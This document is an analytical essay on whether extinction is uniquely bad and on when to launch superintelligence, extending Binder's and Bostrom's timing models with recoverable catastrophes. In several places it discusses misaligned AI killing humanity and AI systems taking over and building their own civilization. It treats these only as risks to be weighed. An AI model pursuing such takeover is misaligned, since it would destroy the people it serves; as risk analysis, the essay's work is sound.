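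*Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Frick conflates caring about people for their own sake with caring about them only on condition that they exist. Someone could deny that people are mere containers for happiness and still think that a good life is worth starting for the sake of the person who would live it. If that is right, Frick needs a further argument that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence.

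Someone who rejects any duty to create happy people can still think extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick explores the idea that humanity itself has final value, meaning it matters for its own sake, and that we should respond by sustaining it. Extinction would destroy this value, but the example catastrophe would not if humanity survived it. Frick's idea therefore restores part of the gap Parfit saw between near-extinction and extinction, without counting unborn happy people. It would not settle how large the gap is, and greedy neutrality might still absorb the gap.

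In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a narrower position based on contractualism, which judges actions by whether we can justify them to each person they affect. She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilization would end, existing people would suffer or die, and people would experience psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. Both also apply to the example catastrophe, and its survivors would have far longer to suffer the trauma.

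In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek challenge an assumption they find in both Frick and Finneron-Burns, that people who never exist cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to exist. If they did have such a claim, the loss from a catastrophe would again include the future lives it prevents, but we might also have a duty to have as many happy children as possible.

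### What prevention is worth to people now alive

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered what his argument would mean for a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. Extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a loss he judged comparable in scale to the harm from continuing poverty, hunger and disease. For such a utilitarian, reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", and the choice of where to work would depend on detailed calculations of where they could do the most good.

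Bostrom thought this could change if some people now alive had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the resources of space. How much would depend on whether those resources kept improving their lives. Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people of modest means, but future technology might turn wealth into much longer and richer lives. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want progress to be fast as well as safe, because it would not be enough for the species to survive if everyone now alive died first.

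Lewis tried the kind of calculation Bostrom had in mind, ignoring any such extension of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would cut this risk by a hundredth. In his model, 247 billion life-years were at stake, and one year of the programme would save an expected 330,000 of them. He estimated the cost at $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200.

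That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much extra healthcare spending in rich countries. Lewis stressed how rough the estimate is. Changing the shape of the probability distributions alone can double or halve it, and if the risk were ten times easier to reduce, the cost would be a tenth as high.

We can adapt his estimate to the example catastrophe, which would destroy half as many life-years as extinction. If it were as likely as extinction and as easy to prevent, the mean cost would be about $18,400 per life-year saved. If it were ten times as likely, and the same money still cut its probability by a hundredth, the cost would fall to about $1,840. People who care only about the present generation therefore have good reason to focus on more likely disasters, even if humanity would eventually recover from them.

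In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's existing cost-benefit methods to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

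They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

- At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the reduction saves an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans.
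- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, whose share is worth $517 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even for that last group alone. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

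The least certain number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. That is plausible, but it rests on judgement. For Americans now alive, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.077 percentage points, only slightly below that figure.

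The result also depends on the method of valuing lives. When Shulman and Thornley instead assign $100,000 to each healthy year of life, the benefit of the smaller reduction is about $412 billion. If 80% of that goes to people now alive, their share is about $330 billion, less than the cost. With the larger reduction, the benefits easily exceed the cost under either method.

One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This is more than the proposed pandemic measures cost, so the case for them doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events.

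Policies based on the interests of people now alive would differ from policies that give the far future full weight. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. On these figures, most nuclear wars would be recoverable, so preventing them is a higher priority for the present generation than for the long-term future.

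Refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilization would save few people now alive, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion annually.

They argue that these differences would have only a small effect on existential risk, because the most effective measures pass both tests and each further measure has less risk left to remove. For example, suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Halving the first chance removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but then halving the second removes only 0.25.

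### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Parfit expected most people to think that the larger difference was between peace and near-extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Those who chose the latter counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

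The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to different versions of the question. One version replaced the human victims with zebras. Another described a catastrophe that sterilized people instead of killing them. A third asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that survivors might recover. The last said that humanity would recover and have a very long future, better than today in every way.

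| Version of the question | British sample finding extinction uniquely bad | American sample finding extinction uniquely bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Every increase over the basic version was statistically significant except the American result for sterilization. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the version with a very good future. In a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%.

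Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and British sterilization results support the claim about immediate victims, because more people chose the second difference when there was less immediate human suffering. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that the answers to the basic question may not reflect people's considered views.

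But the basic question left open whether the survivors would recover. Someone who gives future people full weight but thinks that losing 80% of humanity would probably end civilization for good should also choose the first difference. The third version described recovery as possible and the last as guaranteed, so some of the increase may come from changed beliefs about recovery. We therefore can't infer from the experiments exactly how many people hold a person-affecting view.

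In a separate survey, the same researchers asked 183 people in the United States more directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4. People who gave higher answers were somewhat more likely to consider extinction bad.

People in newer surveys also express concern beyond the present generation. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample considered extinction within the next century bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing extinction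 risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

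## When to build advanced AI if the whole future counts

Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, might make humanity safer by, for example, helping governments avoid war and protecting people against new bioweapons. These possible benefits favor building it soon, but safety researchers need time to make the launch less dangerous.

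On the impersonal view, the risk of a war or pandemic is a reason to build advanced AI sooner only in proportion to the long-term value the catastrophe would destroy. Someone who directly compares the yearly risk of nuclear war with the risk of extinction from AI treats the two outcomes as equally bad, although humanity would probably recover from the war.

### Dangers that waiting prolongs

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), an early attempt to weigh these risks, starts from a guess that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. It assumes that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, and compares this reduction with Ord's estimates of other existential risks.

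Ord puts all natural risks combined at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of risk. He puts the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at around 1 in 1,000 each per century, and the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. These add up to roughly 0.003% a year, hundreds of times less than the one percentage point of AI risk that a year of research is supposed to remove. These estimates are small because Ord counts only the wars and pandemics that humanity never recovers from.

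New technologies are a much better reason for haste. Ord estimates the existential risk per century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* combines these into a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If an aligned superintelligence came first, it could help people handle the other technologies safely, but hurrying to build it leaves less time to make it safe. The paper's preferred policy is therefore differential technological development, which means slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

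Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, a civilization that develops faster spends less time at every dangerous level. Stopping is worst, because the risk then accumulates forever. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high.

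That result is about technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up some technologies but not safety measures can increase total risk. And if the danger lies in the experiment itself, as it does with a transition risk, doing the experiment sooner doesn't change the danger. Their argument is a reason to seek protection from existing dangers quickly, but not to launch a superintelligence before it is reasonably safe.

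### Binder's model

Binder's 2021 model puts the two considerations into one formula. Let λ be the yearly risk of extinction without superintelligence, and let P(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched in year t is aligned. An aligned one secures humanity's full potential, and a misaligned one causes extinction. If λ is constant, humanity has a chance of e^(−λt) of surviving until year t, so its overall chance of success is

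W(t) = e^(−λt) × P(t)

Each extra year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion λ and raises the second by a proportion P′/P, where P′ is the yearly increase in P. Waiting therefore pays as long as

P′/P > λ

The gain from safety work has to be measured as a proportional increase in P, humanity's chance of success. Raising P from 50% to 51% is a 2% increase, while raising it from 98% to 99% is an increase of only about 1%.

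Suppose that the launch risk, q = 1 − P, falls steadily at a rate r. Then P′ equals r × q, and the best moment to launch is when r × q/(1 − q) equals λ. Solving for q gives

q = λ/(r + λ)

With r at 10% a year and λ at 0.1%, humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to about 1%. Before then, the benefit of another year of safety work outweighs the danger of waiting.

The model assumes that the background danger never passes by itself, so a civilization that never launches superintelligence is certain to die out eventually. Even a very dangerous launch would therefore be better than none. But if humanity could reach lasting safety without superintelligence, waiting indefinitely might be best.

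Binder also noticed that a national government may accept more risk than humanity should. Part of the reason is that a nuclear war humanity recovers from could still permanently end a particular state. If a government sees a 1% yearly chance of its own country's destruction, then under the formula it should launch once launch risk falls to 9%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore lead that government to launch, while more patient developers might have waited until the risk was 1%.

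### Adding recoverable catastrophes

Binder's λ covers only extinction. We can extend the model to the example catastrophe by letting μ be its yearly chance and c the expected share of the future's value it destroys, with extinction counted as 1. If such catastrophes strike at random at a rate μ, the expected share left after t years is e^(−cμt). The yearly rate of loss from waiting is therefore λ + c × μ, which replaces λ in both of Binder's formulas.

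The table uses r = 10%, λ = 0.1%, μ = 1% and a launch risk of 30% today. The middle case for the example catastrophe is c = 0.14, and setting c = 1 treats the catastrophe as if it were extinction.

| c | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch risk at the best time | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 34 years |
| 0.05 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 30 years |
| 0.14 | 0.24% | 2.3% | 25 years |
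| 0.5 | 0.60% | 5.7% | 17 years |
| 1 | 1.10% | 9.9% | 11 years |

In the first row, all of the loss from waiting comes from extinction risk. In the last row, ten elevenths of it comes from the example catastrophe. When recovery is likely and the rebuilt world's prospects are good, the exact value of c hardly matters, because raising it from zero to 0.05 shortens the wait by only four years.

Counting the catastrophe as extinction is a much worse mistake. If c is really 0.05 and humanity launches after 11 years instead of 30, the expected value of the future falls from 94% to 89% of what certain success would be worth. That is a relative loss of about 6%, slightly more than humanity would lose if the catastrophe were certain.

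Waiting 30 years instead of 11 raises the chance of at least one example catastrophe during the wait from 10% to 26%. Someone who follows the table accepts that additional chance of four billion deaths to reduce the launch risk from about 10% to 1.5%.

If a rebuilt civilization would have better prospects than ours, c is negative and the best wait is even longer. When c is −0.09, the best wait is 57 years. At −0.1, the expected benefit of rebuilding exactly cancels the extinction risk, and waiting is worthwhile for as long as safety improves at all. Few people would want to base a policy on that, since it depends entirely on a hopeful guess that the survivors would do better than we would.

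### How dangerous each year of waiting is

Ord's estimates for risks other than AI come to about 9% per century, or 0.09% a year, so λ = 0.1% fits them well. Other forecasters give lower figures. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record on short-range questions, gave 1% and 9%. Spread evenly over the period, the extinction forecasts come to about 0.08% a year for the experts and 0.013% for the superforecasters. Both include AI, so the background risk without it must be lower.

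The 1% used for μ looks much too high for an event as severe as the example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts considered a world where AI advances rapidly. Their median chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The difference of five percentage points is equivalent to about 0.07% a year, less than a tenth of the assumed 1%, and a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would be rarer still. Subtracting medians is rough, though, and some of the experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

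Smaller disasters are far more frequent. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, put the chance of a natural pandemic killing more than a million people within ten years at 22%, or about 2.5% a year. They put the ten-year chance for biological weapons at 2.2%. A yearly chance of 1% is therefore reasonable for events thousands of times smaller than the example catastrophe, but combining it with the example's value of c would be wrong.

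The next table gives the recalculated best wait, again with a starting launch risk of 30%. For the tournament, μ is the yearly chance of catastrophe minus the chance of extinction. For the 2026 survey, which did not separate the two in this way, the table assumes that a seventh of the 0.07% is extinction.

| Source of background risk | λ | μ | Wait if c = 0.05 | Wait if c = 0.5 | Wait if c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
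| Original assumptions | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 17 years | 11 years |
| Tournament experts | 0.08% | 0.21% | 35 years | 28 years | 24 years |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.013% | 0.11% | 51 years | 38 years | 32 years |
| 2026 survey, without AI | 0.01% | 0.06% | 54 years | 43 years | 38 years |

Newer, lower estimates of how often catastrophes happen therefore strengthen the impersonal case for waiting. They also make errors in c matter less, because when catastrophes are rare, even the largest value of c adds little to the loss from a year's delay.

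The starting launch risk is also a judgement, because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity. The starting figure affects how long it takes to reach the risk at which humanity should launch, but not that risk itself. Starting from 75% instead of 30% adds nine years to every wait in the original table, and starting from 10% subtracts 11. With a 10% start, someone who counted the example catastrophe as extinction would launch at once, while someone who put c at 0.05 would wait 19 years.

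### How quickly safety improves

The rate r matters more than any other number in the model, and nobody has measured it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same condition for waiting that Binder uses, but applies it to an AI company that does not know how productive its safety research will be. Gan fits the model to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the fitted model, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. The last row of this table uses that speed, and the other rows use constant rates.

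| Fall in launch risk | c near 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year | 92 years | 73 years | 13 years | no wait |
| 10% a year | 34 years | 30 years | 17 years | 11 years |
| 50% a year | 10 years | 9 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Half every 2.9 months | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

When progress is fast, AI becomes safe to launch before much background risk builds up, so the amount of long-term value a recoverable catastrophe would destroy (c) barely affects the best launch date. When progress is slow, c can determine whether it is better to launch today or wait most of a century.

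Progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid improvement, lasting weeks or months, once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. Fast progress might continue for about a year, followed by several years of moderate progress and then very slow progress. If so, the long waits in the tables are too long, because most of the later years would contribute little.

If launch risk fell by 10% a year and then stopped falling after ten years, humanity should launch in the tenth year, at a risk of 11%, for every value of c from zero to 1. Waiting longer would add danger without any benefit. A gradual levelling off has less effect on the date. If the risk could never go below 5%, the best wait at c = 0.05 would be 29 years instead of 30, but the launch risk would be over 6%.

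If research instead removed one percentage point a year from the original 30%, as the 2022 paper assumed, removing the last point would be nearly as valuable as removing the first. Humanity should then wait the full 30 years if c is below 0.9. Launching earlier would be better only if the catastrophe were almost as bad as extinction. If c is 1, the best time to launch would be after about 21 years.

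### When waiting changes the risks

The calculations so far assume that the catastrophe and the safety work are independent, but the death of half of humanity would almost certainly interrupt AI research. Survivors might lose what researchers had learned and have to start again from a launch risk of 30%. If they then waited as long as is optimal in the model, the setback would only expose them to more years of background danger.

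Suppose impatient survivors launched AI at a 30% risk, when the original civilization would have waited for the risk to fall to 1.5%. This would raise c from 0.05 to about 0.33 and cut the original civilization's best wait from 30 years to 20. A much smaller war could have a similar effect if it destroyed an international agreement to wait and started a race. Such wars are more likely than the example catastrophe, so they may be a better argument against a long delay.

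Existing AI systems are also a danger during a pause because, as Gan points out, a pause stops the risk from training stronger models but not the risk from operating current ones. If existing systems added 0.5% a year to the risk of extinction, the best wait at c = 0.05 would be only 16 years. Bostrom warns that systems just short of full superintelligence could also spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between rival states enough to cause a major war.

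The pause itself might do harm. Among the possibilities Bostrom lists are:

- Research moves into secret military programmes with less oversight.
- Governments build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, and the future becomes more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

A permanent ban would be especially bad on the impersonal view if superintelligence were the only way out of the dangerous period. But racing to build it is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2024 recommendation that the United States stay well ahead of its rivals so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety. China might start a preventive war before the United States succeeded, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could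 empower a dictator at home. Racing could therefore make the catastrophes it is meant to prevent more likely.

Rivals also limit how long anyone can wait alone. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading developer that pauses by itself loses the lead after 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and Gan uses this as the maximum delay. Waiting 20 or 30 years would require an international agreement that lasted that long.

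The value of c makes little difference to the decision for pauses of about a year. Under the original assumptions, the first year of delay reduces launch risk from 30% to 27%, which raises the chance of a safe launch by about 4% in relative terms. That year of delay loses 0.15% of the future's value if c is 0.05, and 1.1% even if the example catastrophe counts as extinction.

A year could be worth much more than that. In Gan's scenario, launching at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The company can instead put all its computing power into safety research for a year before it starts developing its models. Its computing power quadruples every year, so it can then follow the original schedule with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. The risk falls to 8% and no milestone is delayed by more than a year, though customers lose 13% of the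 value of five years of AI services. This works only if safety research is productive enough, which the company can't know beforehand.

### If AI leaves the dangers in place

Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all background risk. Suppose instead that it removes only half, and the rest continues until some fixed date whether or not anyone launches. Each year of delay then loses half as much value, and the best wait grows from 30 years to 37 at c = 0.05, and from 17 to 23 at c = 0.5. If AI removed none of the risk, protection from wars and pandemics would be no reason to hurry.

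Advanced AI could also make the world permanently more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which AI speeds up economic growth but does not reduce existential risk, and the danger rises with consumption. Extinction is then inevitable, and faster growth brings it closer. The risk an ideal planner would accept for the extra growth depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value. If it loses value fast, the planner tolerates very little risk, however large the growth.

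The argument for haste therefore holds only if the AI is protective as well as aligned. A system might do what its owners want and still leave several armed states hostile to one another. A low chance of misalignment would not be enough to make launching such a system a success in Binder's sense.

Few impersonal analyses yet include all these complications. Bostrom's 2026 models count only people now alive, and he left the impersonal analysis for later work.

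### Barnett's objections to waiting

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues against using long-term value to justify delaying AI. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could build a civilization of their own, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave Earth lifeless. Barnett considers the AI case a disaster for the eight billion people who would die, but not the loss of a future in space.

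We can account for this objection by reducing the value lost in a failed launch. If an AI civilization would have 80% of the value of a human one, failure would destroy only a fifth of a unit. With the original assumptions, the best wait would fall from 30 years to 14 at c = 0.05, and from 17 years to less than one at c = 0.5.

The 80% figure is hard to defend, however. The AI systems might not be conscious, in which case their civilization could be worth nothing in itself. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because nothing about biology should make it the only possible source of moral value. But even conscious systems might pursue goals that create little happiness or much suffering. A commenter, Charlie Guthmann, expected with very little confidence that a misaligned AI would be worse than people at turning resources into wellbeing.

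Barnett's second objection is that delay hardly makes AI safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and corrected them, and Barnett expects AI to improve in the same way. If that is right, r is close to zero while developers wait. Starting from a launch risk of 30%, the first year of waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 0.35% a year when c is 0.05, or 2.6% when c is 1. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if safety improves very slowly, provided that the catastrophes that could happen in the meantime are mostly recoverable.

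Learning from experience works when people survive the early failures, so it would not help after a launch that caused extinction. Another commenter, titotal, agreed that society learns to adapt as a technology spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very quick. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, partly because rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But AI would also be much more capable in the rapid scenario, so the comparison doesn't show how much a deliberate delay would help.

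Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because nearly a billion people could die while waiting for better medicine. With the original assumptions and c at 0.05, the impersonal calculation supports the same two choices without counting those deaths. Ten years of background danger would destroy about 1.5% of the future's value, slightly more than the one-point reduction in extinction risk would save. With the superforecasters' lower background risks, the loss would be only 0.2%, and the ten-year delay would also be worthwhile on the impersonal view.

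His broadest objection is that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, so such effects should not outweigh large, certain harms to people alive today. A delay matters in the long run only if it makes the future permanently better. If AI systems will end up in control anyway, a careful launch might only postpone that outcome. Guthmann replied that some distant effects are easier to foresee than others. An observer five million years ago could not have predicted human history in detail, but might have guessed that a species as capable as humans would come to dominate chimpanzees.

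Doubt about lasting effects shortens the best wait but does not always eliminate it. If avoiding a failed launch had only a one-in-ten chance of making a permanent difference, the best wait would be about seven years at c = 0.05. At c = 0.5 it would be zero, because the danger of waiting would outweigh the small expected benefit of a safer launch.

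## When to build advanced AI if only people now alive count

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If an aligned superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would cost tens of millions of people the chance of a much longer life. These losses matter most on the present-generation account, but on the impersonal view they are too small to affect the best launch date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have a risky operation now or wait for a possible better surgeon and risk dying first.

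### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

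(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit applies to the risk of extinction. The tolerable risk of misalignment could be higher, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone.

The 1,400-year figure has since appeared in the general press. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and calls the estimate theoretical. Some commenters on the paper found the number arbitrary, but the limit stays high for much smaller gains. It is 80% if people could expect 200 more years of life, and 33% if they could expect 60, a gain of only 20 years.

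This first model is weak because it allows only two options, building advanced AI now or never building it. Someone who would accept a 90% risk if those were the only options should still wait a year if waiting would halve the risk.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model includes the option of delaying launch. Let m0 be yearly mortality before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 yearly mortality after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the current launch risk, and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk.

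During a year of waiting, a share m0 of people die and miss a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The year itself is worth m1 of a 1,400-year life to those who live through it. In return, launch risk falls by r × p. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

r × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

With r at 10% a year, this comes to 19%. If the risk today is 30%, it takes about 4.3 years to fall to 19%. On the impersonal view, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best wait was 30 years when the example catastrophe counted as 0.05 of an extinction, and humanity launched at a risk of 1.5%. The two formulas are nearly the same, but Binder's includes only dangers to humanity's future, about 0.15% a year in that case, while Bostrom's includes every death.

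People now alive have a life expectancy of 1,016 years if AI is launched after 4.3 years and 980 years if it is launched at once, so most of the benefit comes from launching at all rather than from waiting. Assuming a lifespan longer than 1,400 years would hardly change the best launch date. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the best wait would be 4.1 years, because a longer possible life increases both the loss from dying in an early launch and the loss from dying before a late one.

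People now alive should wait longest when safety progress is moderate. If launch risk falls by only 5% a year, they should launch immediately, because too many would die while waiting for a small improvement. At 20% a year they should wait 5.1 years, but at 50% a year only 3.7, because the work is done sooner. When risk falls by 2% a year, the best wait is 73 years on the impersonal calculation with c at 0.05, but zero on Bostrom's.

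### What the example catastrophe adds

Bostrom does not model a catastrophe that sets technology back, so the waits we get by adding one to his formula are ours, not his. We give the example catastrophe a 1% yearly chance, as in the impersonal calculation, and assume that a successful launch would prevent it.

| Losses counted while waiting | Yearly chance of missing a long life | Launch risk at the best time | Best wait |
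| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deaths | 2.5% | 19% | 4.3 years |
| Also deaths in the catastrophe | 3.0% | 23% | 2.9 years |
| Also the setback for survivors | 3.5% | 25% | 1.7 years |

The second row adds half a percentage point because the catastrophe kills half of all people. The third adds another half point because a 200-year setback delays superintelligence until long after the survivors have lived out their remaining 40 years.

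That setback was the smallest part of the catastrophe's harm to the future as a whole, but it harms people now alive nearly as much as the deaths do. Suppose the catastrophe strikes today, when people could otherwise expect to live an average of 1,016 more years. The four billion who die lose all of those years, and the four billion who survive lose 976 of them. Together, people now alive keep only 2% of their expected life-years, so the catastrophe is 98% as bad for them as extinction. Without the prospect of life extension, it would be about half as bad as extinction. Even with only a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would extend anyone's life in time, it would be 85% as bad.

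The losses from much shorter setbacks also differ greatly between the two accounts. The last column of this table uses Bostrom's mortality rate of 2.5% a year.

| Length of setback | Share of a billion-year future lost | Survivors who die before it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 0.000001% | 22% |
| 50 years | 0.000005% | 71% |
| 200 years | 0.00002% | 99% |

A war that killed few people but destroyed the world's chip factories could therefore be one of the worst possible events for people now alive, if it delayed a cure for ageing by decades. A ten-year setback would do much less harm if safety research continued in the meantime. Launching after ten years instead of 4.3 lowers life expectancy by only about 4%, because the later launch is safer.

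Ageing still shortens the wait more than catastrophe does. Even in the bottom row of the first table, ordinary mortality accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 percentage points, and that row assumes a 1% yearly chance of the example catastrophe, which is much too high. The 2026 expert survey implied a chance of about 0.06% a year for disasters not involving AI that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Even if all of these disasters were as bad as the example, they would shorten the 4.3-year wait by only about two months.

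### How quickly people actually die

The 2.5% mortality rate is also too high for short waits. It implies 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, with an average of 40 years left. But most people with decades left face little risk of dying in the next few years.

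If mortality stayed at 0.8%, the best wait would be about 15 years instead of 4.3, and launch risk would fall to 6.5%. That wait is probably somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If their remaining lifetimes instead range evenly from zero to 80 years, the best wait is about nine years. Adding the example catastrophe at 1% a year, with its setback, shortens the wait to five years.

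Bostrom's simplification therefore makes the wait in his basic model too short, perhaps by a factor of two or three, which matters to anyone using the model to choose a date. The two accounts still differ widely, since even 15 years is half the wait on the impersonal account.

### What changes the wait

Bostrom varies his assumptions to see how the best date changes. The next table applies his formulas to the same example, with a starting risk of 30%, r at 10%, and no catastrophe.

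| Assumption | Launch risk at the best time | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | 19% | 4.3 years |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 7% | 15 years |
| Other medicine has already halved mortality | 10% | 10.5 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 16% | 6.5 years |
| The same discount, but life after launch is twice as good | 26% | 1.6 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 20% | 4.0 years |

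Discounting lengthens the wait in the basic model because most of the benefit would come centuries from now, while a failed launch would kill people soon. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 discounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%.

If life after launch is much better as well as longer, the same impatience can favor an earlier launch, because people who discount the future want the better life to start sooner. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait is 4.2 years without discounting and 1.6 years with it.

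The quality of life after advanced AI matters only up to a point. Once that life would be good enough, people mainly want the best chance of living to see it, and improving it further does not change that chance. At a 3% discount rate and with r at 10%, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above 35%.

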